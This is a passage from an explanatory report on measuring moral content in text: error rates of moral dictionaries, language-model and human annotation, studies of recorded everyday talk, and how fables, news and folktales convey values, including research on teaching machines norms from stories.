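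The errors also make collections look more alike than they are. In the example, a tenfold difference in true prevalence shrinks to little more than twofold. This assumes that both collections have the same error rates, which is doubtful. Stories that show their values through action probably lower a dictionary's sensitivity, while recipes full of words like "clean" and "serve" lower its specificity. Specificity also falls as texts get longer. With the 1-in-500 chance of an accidental match used earlier, it is about 0.95 for 25-word comments but only about 0.61 for 250-word pages, so about 39 percent of pages with no moral content would be counted as moral.

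If the error rates are known, the formula can be rearranged to recover the true share:

true share = (observed share − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction works badly for rare conditions, because a small error in the assumed specificity changes the estimate a lot. An observed share of 5.75 percent implies a true share of 3 percent if specificity is 0.95, but about 10 percent if it is 0.97. If specificity is 0.94, the formula gives a negative share, which is impossible.

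The missing rates can't be calculated from accuracy scores. For a measure that only answers yes or no, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.625 for the illustrative dictionary. That is within the range the Mformer researchers reported for word counts, so the figures are at least plausible. But a dictionary with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.65 would have the same AUC, and its results would be 42.5 percent for the rich collection and about 36 percent for the poor one.

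### Measured error rates

Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) come close to measuring a dictionary's sensitivity in *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*. They counted how often four automated tools matched human labels on 80,700 texts, each of which annotators had labeled with at least one foundation. MoralStrength, which adds ratings of relevance and strength to the original dictionary's words, matched on 1,199 texts, or 1.5 percent.

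That figure is much too low to use as the sensitivity in the formula, because Greco and colleagues counted a text as correct only if the tool's labels matched all of the text's labels exactly. A tool that detected only care in a text labeled with both care and fairness would get no credit for that text. Under the same rule, two classifiers based on BERT each labeled only about 13 percent of the texts correctly. The comparison between tools is more informative, since each BERT classifier matched roughly nine times as many texts as MoralStrength, though one of them had the advantage of training on two of the five datasets.

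Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, provide evidence about the opposite error, using a dictionary meant to cover more than obvious moral vocabulary. They started with 130 German words, such as those for "freedom" and "guilt", added words that tend to occur near them, and cleaned the result by hand. The final list has 3,000 entries, some of which, such as the German for "guise", are used to moralize only in certain contexts.

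The researchers used the list to retrieve short passages from seven kinds of German text, including parliamentary debates, court reports and Wikipedia discussions. Trained readers then decided which passages were moralizations, meaning that they appeal to a moral value to support a demand. A complaint that the mayor ignores child poverty while wasting millions qualifies, but a neutral description of research on child poverty doesn't. Only 18 percent of the passages in the training and development sets were moralizations. The share in the test set was 45 percent, mainly because three experts reread the passages that the first readers had called neutral and reclassified many of them as moralizations.

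These percentages measure precision, the share of flagged texts that really have the property, and precision depends heavily on the collection. The illustrative dictionary has a precision of 72 percent in the rich collection and 16 percent in the poor one, although its specificity is 0.95 in both. Becker and colleagues' results can't be used to estimate sensitivity, because every passage they read contained at least one dictionary word. They were looking for arguments with a demand, so they would have excluded a scene like the one in which Tomas's grandmother fetches the third plate, even if it had contained a listed word.

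The increase from 18 to 45 percent is perhaps the more important result. The dictionary was the same in both cases, so most of the increase came from more careful reading. Almost half of the demands in the moralizations were implicit, as when a writer says that women still earn less than men and leaves readers to conclude that employers should pay them equally.

### Language models as detectors

Researchers increasingly use language models because these can take account of context. In *Large Language Models meet moral values* (2025), Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues tested six models on the Reddit comments that Trager and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 did best, and the models' performance differed considerably between political comments and those about everyday life. Trager and colleagues found that two small language models did worse than BERT classifiers trained for the task, though all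 the models in both studies are now old.

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, measured misses and false alarms for three larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick). They used more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages, labeled by nearly 700 people. Their statistical method estimates the correct label and each annotator's reliability together, rather than assuming that the majority is right. On average, humans missed 52.7 percent of the texts that expressed a given moral foundation, while the models missed 19.4 percent. The models had a higher false alarm rate, at 16.1 percent compared with 10.1 percent for humans.

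Putting these rates into the formula shows how they would affect estimates of prevalence. Skorski and Landowska's rates are averages for single foundations, so the true share in their rows is the share of texts expressing one foundation, such as care.

| Measure | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed if true share is 30% | Observed if true share is 3% | True share at which errors cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
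| Dictionary (illustrative) | 0.30 | 0.95 | 12.5% | 5.75% | 7% |
| Human annotators | 0.473 | 0.899 | 21% | 11% | 16% |
| Language models | 0.806 | 0.839 | 35% | 18% | 45% |

The language models are most accurate in the rich collection and least accurate in the poor one, where their estimates would be six times the true share. Replacing a dictionary with a language model can therefore turn an undercount into a large overcount. Treating a model's higher figure for a sample of everyday text as moral content that the dictionary missed would be a mistake, at least without checking how often the model flags texts that have none.

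Skorski and Landowska believe that human annotators overlook moral content. They asked an independent expert to review posts in which a model had found much more moral content than the annotators, and the expert sided with the model in most cases. But they also report that no annotator detected moral language in a comment that includes the words "It's immoral and extremely disrespectful". It seems unlikely that every annotator overlooked those words. If the comment comes from the Reddit corpus, some annotators may have labeled it "thin morality", which belongs to no moral foundation. Some of the apparent misses could then reflect disagreement over categories.

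Becker and colleagues' results give more reason for caution. They asked five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to classify 150 passages, 73 of which the corpus labels as moralizations. The models labeled 59 percent of the passages as moralizations, the three experts 38 percent on average, and two less experienced student assistants 23 to 24 percent. Many of the false alarms were neutral uses of words such as "duty" and "responsibility", and most of the misses were implicit demands. The models thus had some of the same weaknesses as a dictionary. These were fairly small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may well rely less on obvious moral words.

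The way text is selected also affects nearly every test of this kind. To oversample comments that looked moral, Trager and colleagues drew half of their sample from the 5 percent most similar to a list of moral seed words. A corpus selected this way probably contains more explicit moral language than ordinary text does, so both dictionaries and language models may appear more sensitive than they would be on refund chats or recipes.

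All of these calculations also assume that each text has a correct answer. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) studied 23 annotators who had labeled a collection of 35,108 tweets and found low to moderate agreement on every foundation. They trained a BERT classifier to predict individual annotators' labels. Without information about who had supplied them, its average F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was 62.6 out of 100. The score rose to 66.8 when the classifier could learn how readily each person used each label, and to 72.8 when it could also learn how each person interpreted different kinds of text.

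So at least some of the disagreement is predictable and doesn't come from careless mistakes. Some annotators apply a label more freely, while others seem to notice different things in the same tweet. The true share of a collection that fits a label may then depend on how people read it, and the correction formula can only recover the share for the annotators whose labels were used to measure the errors.

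## Moral content in recorded everyday talk

Having people read every text avoids the faults of word lists. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (2023), by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, reports a count made this way from recorded conversations. Coders found moral content in only 4.7 percent of 50,961 snippets of speech, although people in a separate survey estimated that 21.5 percent of their conversations touch on morality. If the coders could recognize values that speakers only imply, the low figure is strong evidence that word lists don't miss much moral content in everyday language.

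### Three estimates of moral talk

For the survey, Atari and colleagues recruited 581 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They asked 354 of them what percent of their daily conversations touch on morality, and the average answer was 25.2. When the question was how many conversations out of 100 touch on morality, the average was 24.3, but the median was only 15, so some very high answers pulled up the average. When morality was one of 15 topics on a list, its average fell to 17.9 percent, compared with 22.7 percent for food, the most common topic. The other participants divided a pie chart of the previous day's conversations into topics. The overall figure of 21.5 percent is the average of their result and the other three.

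The recordings came from the Electronically Activated Recorder, a phone app that records a few moments of sound several times an hour from morning to night. The 542 people who carried it, all in the United States, came from four groups in other research: healthy adults in a meditation study, women with breast cancer and their partners, adults who had recently separated from a spouse, and people aged 65 to 90. Three of the four groups wore the recorder only on weekends, so the recordings probably contain little talk from an ordinary working day.

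At least three trained undergraduates read the transcript of each snippet and decided whether it was moral. If it was, they also decided which of ten categories it fell into, a virtue and a vice for each moral foundation. An extra label covered thin morality. They coded 3.9 percent of snippets under the foundations and another 0.8 percent as thin morality. The researchers left out transcripts of fewer than three words, so the coders did not see a bare "Sorry" or "Thank you".

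Atari and colleagues also estimated the moral content of 111,886 private Facebook posts. Coders labeled about 7,000 posts, and a BERT classifier trained on those labels found moral content in 2.2 percent of all the posts. This figure is less reliable than the one for speech, because classifiers often miss rare categories. In *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues tested an older kind of neural network on the tweets that Ren and colleagues later reanalyzed. It identified only 34 percent of the tweets coders had labeled for authority and 28 percent of those labeled for purity, though 80 percent of the tweets it identified were correct. A classifier with those error rates would give an estimate less than half the true share. BERT probably does better, but 2.2 percent could still be well below what human coders would have found.

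### How far the coders agreed

For the recordings, Atari and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.80 on whether a snippet was moral. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means that two coders agree half the time, so 0.80 means they agreed on about 90 percent of snippets. Two coders who each marked a random 5 percent of snippets as moral would also agree about 90 percent of the time, because both would leave most snippets unmarked.

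The scores for single categories are even harder to interpret. Agreement on "subversion", the vice opposed to authority, rounds to 1.00, but two coders would also get that score if each marked one snippet in a thousand and they never marked the same one.

Agreement of 90 percent also means that the coders disagreed on many snippets. If three coders read each snippet, two of the three pairs disagree whenever the coders split two to one, so a 10 percent disagreement rate between pairs means that the coders split on about 15 percent of snippets. If a snippet counted as moral when most coders said so, at least 10 percent of all snippets had exactly one coder who called them moral, and counted as non-moral. Including every snippet that any coder called moral would raise the prevalence from 4.7 percent to roughly 15 to 20 percent.

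The Mformer researchers used that looser rule to combine labels for their classifier, so it has precedent. But when only one coder applied a label, nobody knows why. That coder may have caught an implied value that the others missed, read their own norms into an innocent remark, or made a mistake.

### Reported deeds and overheard behavior

Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in everyday life*, found a much higher figure by asking people about events. They signaled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether in the past hour they had committed, been the target of, witnessed or learned about a moral or immoral act. Participants reported such an act in 28.9 percent of 13,240 responses, and moral acts were slightly more common than immoral ones. They decided for themselves which acts counted as moral or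 immoral. The acts they reported included giving a sandwich to a homeless person and smoking in a car full of children, according to *Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014).

Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015), in *Eavesdropping on Character*, used the same kind of recorder as Atari and colleagues but looked for moral behavior rather than moral talk. Three coders listened to each of 19,063 recordings in which a participant spoke and noted whether any of 14 behaviors occurred. The 186 participants were people with rheumatoid arthritis, people in a meditation trial, and women with breast cancer and their partners. The table shows the eight most common behaviors apart from expressions of hope, with an example of each.

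| Behavior | Example | Share of recordings | Coder agreement (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering help or support | "Can I carry that for you?" | 16.2% | 0.51 |
| Complaining | "You make it so difficult!" | 7.8% | 0.74 |
| Showing sympathy or concern | "I don't know why she did such hurtful things to you." | 6.1% | 0.69 |
| Criticizing | "Then get off your butt and fix them lunch." | 4.6% | 0.78 |
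| Showing affection | "I love you; I really do." | 4.2% | 0.95 |
| Praising | "You are doing great!" | 3.8% | 0.67 |
| Showing gratitude | "Thank you so much!" | 3.2% | 0.93 |
| Apologizing | "I am so sorry" | 1.6% | 0.98 |

One recording can contain several of these behaviors, so adding the rates could count the same recording more than once. At least 16.2 percent of recordings must have contained one or more of them, which is over three times the share that Atari's coders called moral.

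That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Coders agreed only moderately on how often people offered help or support. The rate ranged from 4.7 percent in the arthritis group to 20.6 percent among the cancer patients and their partners, who had unusual reasons to support each other. The list of 14 is also broad. It includes pessimism as a negative moral behavior, with the example of someone who doubts that a medication will help.

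A more cautious comparison uses only affection, gratitude and apology, on which the coders agreed closely. Between 4 and 9 percent of recordings contained at least one of these behaviors, depending on how often they occurred in the same recording. The three together are therefore about as common as everything Atari's coders called moral, and possibly twice as common.

### Why the figures differ

The studies counted different things over different lengths of time:

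| What researchers measured | Unit | Share with moral content |
|---|---|---|
| People's estimates of their own talk | A conversation | 21.5% |
| People's reports of moral and immoral acts | The past hour | 28.9% |
| Coders' judgments of transcripts | A short recording | 4.7% |
| Coders' notes on 14 behaviors | A short recording | At least 16.2% |
| A classifier's labels | A Facebook post | 2.2% |

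A conversation is more likely to include moral talk than a recording that lasts less than a minute. Bollich and colleagues recorded 30 or 50 seconds at a time, and their cancer patients came from the same study as Atari's. If every 50 seconds of talk had an independent 4.7 percent chance of containing something moral, five such stretches, a little over four minutes, would have a 21 percent chance, and seven would have a 29 percent chance. Moral talk surely comes in clusters, so real conversations would have to be longer to reach these figures. Much of the apparent gap could still disappear if all the studies counted in the same units.

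Atari and colleagues emphasize the explanation that self-reports are inflated. A question about morality makes people search their memory for examples, and they may include things they only wanted to say. They may also want to appear moral. The survey somewhat supports this explanation, since estimates fell from about 25 to 18 percent when morality was just one topic on a list. Hofmann's participants answered the same question up to 15 times, which could have made them notice acts they would otherwise have ignored.

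But the people who gave estimates weren't the people who wore the recorders, so the study can't show that anyone misjudged their own conversations. It also didn't compare estimates of other topics with the recordings, so the overestimation may not be specific to morality. People might overestimate how often they talk about food by just as much. Self-reports are probably too high, but by an unknown amount.

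Another explanation is that recorders miss moral and immoral acts done without speaking, such as giving someone a sandwich or stealing a bicycle. This could account for much of the difference between the recordings and the figure from Hofmann and colleagues. It can't account for the survey results, because the survey covered only conversations. It also doesn't apply to all of Hofmann's events, which include acts that people only learned about. Participants were more than twice as likely to learn about an immoral act as a moral one. The researchers connect this with gossip, which should turn up in recordings.

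The distinction matters for written text because a writer can describe what people do without talking about it. A recorder in Dana's car would have picked up forty minutes of small talk, but the written description of her evening shows the favor. A low rate of moral talk is therefore poor evidence of how often stories convey values.

### What the coding rules left out

The remaining explanation is that coders ignored norms that speakers followed without mentioning them. Atari's coders trained with a guide that Hoover and colleagues wrote for tweets. It begins with the broad question of whether a text seems to have moral content. It doesn't require any particular word, but it lists typical terms for each category, such as "protect" for care and "unjust" for cheating. It also warns against reading too literally, since a person who wants to "murder" a dog because it is too cute isn't threatening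 harm.

Annotators following the guide should rely mainly on explicit signals and infer what an author meant only when the inference is "strongly defensible". Hoover and colleagues chose this rule to reduce the effect of annotators' own cultural biases on the labels. This caution is well founded, since *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* compared several procedures for finding unstated moral content and found that their reliability varied.

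Under the guide, coders should also use "some degree of conservatism" when adding a second label. For example, if someone prays for a sick friend, the coder should hesitate before marking care as well as purity. This doesn't mean coders should label doubtful texts non-moral.

In practice, the coders went well beyond moral vocabulary. In the examples that Atari and colleagues print, they labeled "I love you too sweet pea" as care. They labeled a remark as betrayal when the speaker imagined a spouse winning a trip to Paris and announcing "I'm not taking you." Neither remark contains a moral word. They also labeled saying "Ew" and calling something disgusting as degradation, which seems too generous if the subject is something like old food. But other adults might well have agreed with them. In *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, adults judged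 parents' remarks that something was dirty to be morally relevant, even though the parents expressed no moral concern.

The coders could mark implied values, and sometimes did. Atari and colleagues don't separate explicit from implicit content, as Trager and colleagues did for Reddit, so it isn't possible to calculate how often. Still, if people constantly hinted at moral judgments in casual conversation, trained coders using this guide should have found more than 4.7 percent. This is the best evidence in the debate that dictionaries aren't missing a vast amount of implicit moral judgment, at least in speech.

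The result is much less informative about norms that people simply follow. Coders using Hoover's guide look for moral sentiment, meaning signs that a speaker regards something as right or wrong. "Can I carry that for you?" contains no such sign, though it is a good example of how to treat someone with heavy bags. A coder could reasonably mark it non-moral under Hoover's guide and as an offer of help under Bollich's. Since the cancer recordings come from the same study, researchers could compare the two sets of labels to see how many offers, apologies and thanks Atari's coders left out.

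Such omissions may have been more likely because Hoover and colleagues developed the guide for tweets about subjects such as protests, a presidential election and sexual misconduct, where they expected to find plenty of moral sentiment. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* similarly criticizes moral psychology experiments, which often use extreme cases such as murder and incest and risk neglecting more ordinary moral questions.

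Researchers who study conversation closely often count much more talk as moral. *Conversation Analysis and genre theory* treats compliments, reproaches and complaints as forms of moral communication, which would include several of Bollich's categories. Robles (2011) goes further in *The Interactive Achievement of Morality in Everyday Talk*. Using more than 50 hours of recordings, mostly video, she argues that morality is relevant even to "the tiniest hitch in social graces". People in conversation are responsible for taking turns and making sense to each other, and they may call someone rude for failing to do so.

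Robles is right that conversation depends on norms, and a transcript in which people take turns does show how turn-taking works. But if that counted as moral content, almost every snippet would qualify, including two people discussing where they parked. A prevalence near 100 percent would not separate conversations that teach something about honesty or kindness from those that teach only when to speak. Bollich's categories seem a better basis for estimating how much the 4.7 percent leaves out, if doubtful ones such as pessimism are dropped.

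### Missing context

A coder who reads only a snippet can also miss values that would be obvious from the whole conversation. If a recorder had caught Dana at the office the next day, the transcript might have read, "I was going in that direction anyway." A coder who didn't know about the detour of forty minutes each way would see a remark about a route and miss the white lie that spares the cleaner from feeling indebted. Similarly, a coder would need to know about the vase to recognize Tomas's "I was throwing the ball indoors" as a confession.

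Transcripts make this problem worse. Bollich's coders could hear a participant's tone of voice, but Atari's had only the written words. Bollich's team also transcribed only what the participant said, and some of Atari's examples read like one side of a conversation. In one, the speaker says "Right" twice and then agrees that something is illegal in New York, but a reader can't tell what is illegal or whether the speaker minds. Bollich and colleagues acknowledge that more complex moral behavior is hard to assess from recordings of under a minute.

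Extra context would sometimes remove moral content as well. An apparent accusation may turn out to be a line from a film, and an angry insult may be a running joke between friends. Overall, context would probably raise the count, because most snippets are initially coded as non-moral and could only change to moral. Researchers could test this by giving one group of coders the snippet and another group the surrounding ten minutes, though they would need new recordings because the recorder runs only intermittently.

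More context might not end the disagreements between coders. In *Morality across time*, two coders classified the moral content of events from people's own lives and agreed on 85 percent of the events they both rated. Most documents in a training corpus supply more context than a snippet does, which is one reason not to apply the 4.7 percent figure to them directly.

The figure may also differ in other countries. Everyone in Atari's three studies lived in the United States, and the researchers expect moral talk to differ in societies that punish norm violations more strictly. People there might affirm shared values more often to show that they conform. Or they might take good behavior for granted and mention only violations and good deeds that require unusual sacrifice. In that case, they would have the least reason to mention their strongest norms.

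## Values carried by stories

A story usually supplies the context that a snippet of recorded talk lacks, so a storyteller can make an attitude toward a character's conduct fairly clear without using moral vocabulary. The linguists William Labov and Joshua Waletzky, who analyzed people's spoken accounts of their own experiences, argued in 1967 that a story has no point without what they called "evaluation", by which the teller shows which events matter and how to take them.

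### A fable without its moral

This version of Aesop's fable about the fox and the crow leaves out the closing moral:

> A crow took a piece of cheese from a windowsill and flew up to a branch to eat it. A fox stopped under the tree. "What feathers!" he said. "If your voice is half as beautiful, no other bird will dare to sing." The crow lifted her head and cawed as loudly as she could. The cheese fell, and the fox caught it. "You have a voice, all right," he said when he had swallowed it. "Let me know when you find some more cheese."

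A story conveys values most obviously through its outcome. The crow loses her meal because she wants to show off, which suggests that vanity is harmful. But the fox gets the meal by lying, so a reader who looked only at who was rewarded could just as well conclude that flattery works.

The viewpoint makes readers less likely to draw that conclusion. The story begins with the crow, and readers watch her settle down to eat before the fox appears. If it began with a fox who hadn't fed her cubs for three days, the trick would be the same, but many readers would be glad it worked.

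A storyteller also decides what counts as a problem. In the fable of the fox and the crow, the crow steals the cheese in the first sentence, but the theft has no consequences. Trouble starts only when she is about to lose the cheese. A coder who listed every misdeed would record a theft, though hardly any reader would say the story is about stealing.

The fox's last remark is evaluation in Labov and Waletzky's sense. Nothing happens after he eats the cheese, so the remark serves only to show what to make of the events. Because the fox himself mocks the crow for believing him, the narrator doesn't have to pass judgment.

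Together, these devices suggest the moral that editors usually print, which is to beware of flatterers. This is prudential advice that would help the crow keep its cheese, but it leaves open whether the fox did anything wrong. Most adults would say that he did, but they may be relying on what they already thought about lying for gain, which would be annotator projection. A word count is no better, because one of the longer moral dictionaries lists "beautiful" under care and would count the fox's lie as a point for care.

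### Drawing morals from stories

Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Story Morals*, tested whether a language model could infer the moral of a text. They collected 144 texts averaging 839 words, including folktales, summaries of books and films, personal stories from Reddit and political news. Students wrote roughly 800 morals for them in their own words. GPT-4 summarized each text, answered questions about its protagonist, antagonist and topic, and then stated the moral in one sentence.

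The students' answers varied a lot. For a folktale in which a king clears four observant strangers of stealing a camel, one student wrote that a ruler must be just, and another that intelligence will be rewarded. When two students wrote morals for the same text, the median similarity in meaning was 32 out of 100. The median between a student's moral and GPT-4's was 44, perhaps because GPT-4 often put several themes into one sentence.

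Hobson and colleagues then showed crowd workers three morals for each text, one from GPT-4 and two from students, and asked which fitted best. At least two of the three workers chose GPT-4's moral for 68 percent of the texts, compared with the 26 percent expected from random choices. But the workers' agreement score was only 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The votes look roughly as if every worker had picked GPT-4's moral about 63 percent of the time regardless of the text. GPT-4's morals may have been consistently slightly better, or workers may have liked its style. Hobson and colleagues noticed that workers seemed to favor more explicit morals, and that GPT-4 tended to spell out causes and effects where students wrote maxims such as "Stay true to your convictions".

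The experiment shows that a model can supply a plausible lesson, but it doesn't measure how many texts have one. The prompt asked for the moral of the story without offering "none" as an answer, so GPT-4 would presumably have given a moral even for a text without one. Not every lesson is a norm, either. For an article about a budget dispute in Congress, one student wrote "Your own team can turn against you", which may be useful to know but isn't a claim about how anyone should behave.

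Models may also give stock lessons. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared story morals written by models with ones written by people from 14 language-culture pairs. The models' morals were similar to the human ones and were preferred by people, but varied much less across languages. Measuring implied values with a model could therefore understate how much cultures differ, even if each answer looked right.

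The form of the text matters too. *Towards a perspectival moral history of the novel using LLMs* applies a similar method to Wikipedia plot summaries of more than 9,000 novels. A summary keeps the outcome but loses most of the viewpoint and evaluation, so a one-line summary of the fable might well sound like praise for a clever fox.

### Moral events in the news

News reporters often avoid moral vocabulary on purpose, but they still choose which events to report. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MOKA*, had annotators mark 5,494 "moral events" in 474 articles from US news outlets. In each event, someone's action helps or harms someone else. The annotators recorded who acted, whom the action affected and which moral foundations it involved. They had to judge what the article's author meant to convey, rather than their own reactions to the event.

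One example sentence uses the word "invalidated" about the Defense of Marriage Act, a US law that denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. The word usually sounds negative, and the sentence doesn't mention same-sex couples. But a reader who knows what the law did can tell that invalidating it helped those couples, so the annotators recorded fairness and care.

The articles contain about two moral events for every five sentences, while Atari's coders found moral content in fewer than one in twenty snippets of speech. The comparison is rough, because many of the articles covered subjects such as abortion and gun control, and one sentence can contain several events. But it fits the idea that written accounts of what people do have more moral content than everyday talk.

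Zhang and colleagues then compared methods for identifying which foundations an event involves. Their own system, MOKA, builds on the language model Flan-T5 and adds information about moral words and examples of moral situations.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 56.8% | 45.8 |
| ChatGPT, given a few examples | 75.6% | 46.9 |
| Flan-T5, trained on annotated events | 83.6% | 62.0 |
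| MOKA | 84.3% | 65.3 |

Word counts did worst, though an older version of ChatGPT was hardly better on the F1 score. Most of MOKA's advantage over word counts came from training on annotated events, since Flan-T5 did almost as well without the added moral knowledge.

All four methods were given the location of the event and only had to label it. Finding the events was much harder, and the best version of MOKA had an F1 score of only 48 for picking out the words that mark them. A system like this could help describe the moral content of news, but it would be a poor tool for measuring the amount.

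The annotations also show that outlets on the left, on the right and in the center all reported more cases of right-leaning people or groups harming left-leaning ones than the reverse. A word count could not capture this pattern, because the same words could describe either side harming the other. The data can't show whether the pattern reflects reporters' choices or real events.

### Explicit and implicit values in fairy tales

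Researchers have used both explicit and implicit methods on fairy tales, so the two can be compared on similar texts. Morollon Diaz-Faes, Ribeiro Murteira and Ruskov (2024), in *Values That Are Explicitly Present in Fairy Tales*, counted only words that refer to values. In 90 German, Italian and Portuguese tales, all in nineteenth-century English translations, they found 5,087 such words, or about 57 per tale.

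Mitran, Wu and Piper (2025), in *Probing Narrative Morals*, looked instead at what characters do. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o identify the main character in each of 2,697 folktales from 55 countries and rate how relevant various kinds of conduct, such as caring for others or lying, were to that character's actions. At least one moral foundation was relevant in 98.6 percent of the tales, and three or more in 77 percent. These shares may be somewhat too high, because GPT-4o gave higher ratings than human readers did on a sample of 50 tales.

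Word counts therefore don't seem to underestimate how many fairy tales have moral content. A 1,500-word tale has plenty of chances to include a word from any list. The methods differ mainly in which values they find.

In the German tales, 446 of the 1,840 matches came from the group of words headed by "mother", which counted toward benevolence. Morollon Diaz-Faes and colleagues also treat "step mother" as a negative reference to a value, and argue that a negative reference still counts as a reference to that value. This is reasonable for measuring what a tale is about, but it gives little information about which values the tale presents as good, since a murderous stepmother can raise the count for benevolence.

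Morollon Diaz-Faes and colleagues also read the matches in context and corrected some of them. For example, "faith" meant loyalty rather than piety, and "father" was mostly associated with caring rather than authority. They found that such ambiguities were exceptions. But checking the matches can't identify values that produced no match, and the researchers acknowledge that the tales referred to some values, such as democracy, only implicitly.

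Mitran and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier study that used a moral dictionary on folktales. That study's top words for authority included "father", "emperor" and "servant", which may show only that these characters are common in folktales. The study also concluded that folktales teach more by good examples than by bad ones. Mitran and colleagues found that 55 percent of main characters came across as good and 26 percent as neutral, but virtues did not significantly outweigh vices across the foundations. This is weak evidence against the earlier conclusion, because a test across only five foundations could easily miss a moderate tendency.

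*A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applied the eMFD to 624 tales in two ways. When every word in the sentences about a character was scored, female characters scored higher for care, loyalty and purity, and male characters for fairness and authority. When only words for events, such as "weep" and "hunt", were scored, only the difference in loyalty remained. The original differences were just 1 to 4 percent, and most of them seem to have come from the nouns and adjectives around the characters rather than from what the characters did.

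Hobson and colleagues found a similar contrast when they sorted 1,760 folktales into groups. Sorting by full text produced groups with labels such as "daughter, king, princess" and "hen, woman, little". When they sorted by the morals that GPT-4 had drawn from the tales, the labels included "greed, downfall, fortune" and "cunning, deceit, trickery". These labels look much more like a list of what the tales teach, but the vocabulary is GPT-4's, and its tendency to give stock lessons may make the tales seem more alike than they are.

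### Teaching machines norms from stories

In 2016, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed using stories to teach machines how to behave. An agent could learn by reinforcement, with rewards for acting as people do in stories. A robot sent to collect a prescription might find that robbing the pharmacy is quickest, but in stories about such errands the customer waits in line and pays. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) says that agents trained this way could learn to avoid breaking norms whenever possible. But the method was expensive because crowd workers had to write the stories.

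Frazier and colleagues, including Riedl and Harrison, used existing stories. They note that writers very rarely state the norms in their stories, often because they assume readers already know them. In the American children's comic *Goofus & Gallant*, the norms are easy to identify because Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the boys' names with pronouns, and trained classifiers on half of the sentences to tell good behavior from bad.

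BERT classified 61 percent of the remaining sentences correctly without this training and 91 percent with it. Twenty people who did the same task averaged 82 percent. The trained model probably did better than people because it had learned the comic's recurring patterns as well as its norms.

In a harder test, Frazier and colleagues applied the classifiers to plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook for fiction writers, and to plot summaries of science fiction films and series. They report that the classifiers did adequately without further training, and nearly as well as on the comic after a little training on the new stories. But the correct answers came from crowd workers who had considered whether a character's behavior would be surprising in context. Surprise is a questionable substitute for wrongness, since people can be surprised by a good act, such as giving a kidney to a stranger,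 and expect a bad one, such as a pickpocket stealing a wallet.

Several projects built on this work. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) used the classifier to steer agents toward acceptable behavior while they pursued other tasks. *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022) predicted which principle an action upholds or violates, not just whether the action is good or bad. *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories* (Guan, Liu and Huang, 2022) collected Chinese and English stories to test whether models could connect a plot with its implied moral.

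By 2025, language models were supplying labels that had previously come from people. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, asked crowd workers to choose the principles behind the boys' actions from a list of 27. The workers' choices varied so much that the researchers had GPT-4o choose instead and asked people to check its choices. Models now write stories as well. *TF1-EN-3M* (2025) consists of three million fables that language models wrote for training smaller models. The prompts for the fables were based on the principle "show, don't tell".

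The early classifiers trained on the comic *Goofus and Gallant* are now mostly of historical interest, since models are pretrained on far more stories than any comic could supply, and some developers add stories about AI systems. But unlike most fiction, every sentence in the comic came with a reliable label, because Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well.

### Depicted wrongdoing

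Stories expose a model to many lies, thefts and murders because plots depend on conflict. News also leans toward harm. In the articles that Zhang and colleagues studied, annotators recorded harm 2,060 times and care only 1,348 times. If a model simply learned to do what characters often do, it would learn to behave badly.

A defender of stories can answer that they often reveal a norm by showing someone break it. The story of the grandmother's plates implies something about honesty only because Tomas lied.

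This answer depends on whether stories treat good and bad conduct differently. Mitran and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. They measured whether a tale presents its main character as a hero or a villain separately from how the character behaves, since a tale can present someone who harms others as a hero. Characters who behaved well tended to be presented as heroes (correlation 0.68). GPT-4o made both judgments, so some of this correlation may come from the model's tendency to associate heroes with good behavior.

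Villains can also be attractive. In the fable of the fox and the crow, the fox has the best lines, and many children would rather be him than the crow. Most of them probably enjoy his wit without approving of the trick. But a language model can learn to flatter from the fox whether or not it also learns that the story is a warning.

People who tell their own stories have a further reason to make bad behavior look good. Xi and Singh (2023), in *Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives*, studied 24,672 posts from the Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. They looked at which sentences commenters quoted in their verdicts. Events that imply a bad trait attracted attention and blame. For example, forcing people to do something implies that a person is controlling. Factual background, such as when something happened, generally attracted less attention.

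These readers often picked out the telling detail even though the author controlled the viewpoint. Their comments also put a stated judgment next to the story that prompted it. A corpus that includes both could help a model connect implied values with moral vocabulary, much as the comic's labels did. Most novels come without such comments, though reviews and study guides may partly substitute for them.

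Fictional norms can also differ from real ones. A fairy-tale hero may trick a giant, kill him, keep his gold and be celebrated for it at home. Frazier and colleagues told people labeling the science fiction summaries to judge behavior by the norms of the fictional universe. Those norms are the right ones for understanding a story, but a poor guide to behavior outside it. A model may learn that such norms apply only within their genre, as it presumably learns that dragons exist only in fiction.

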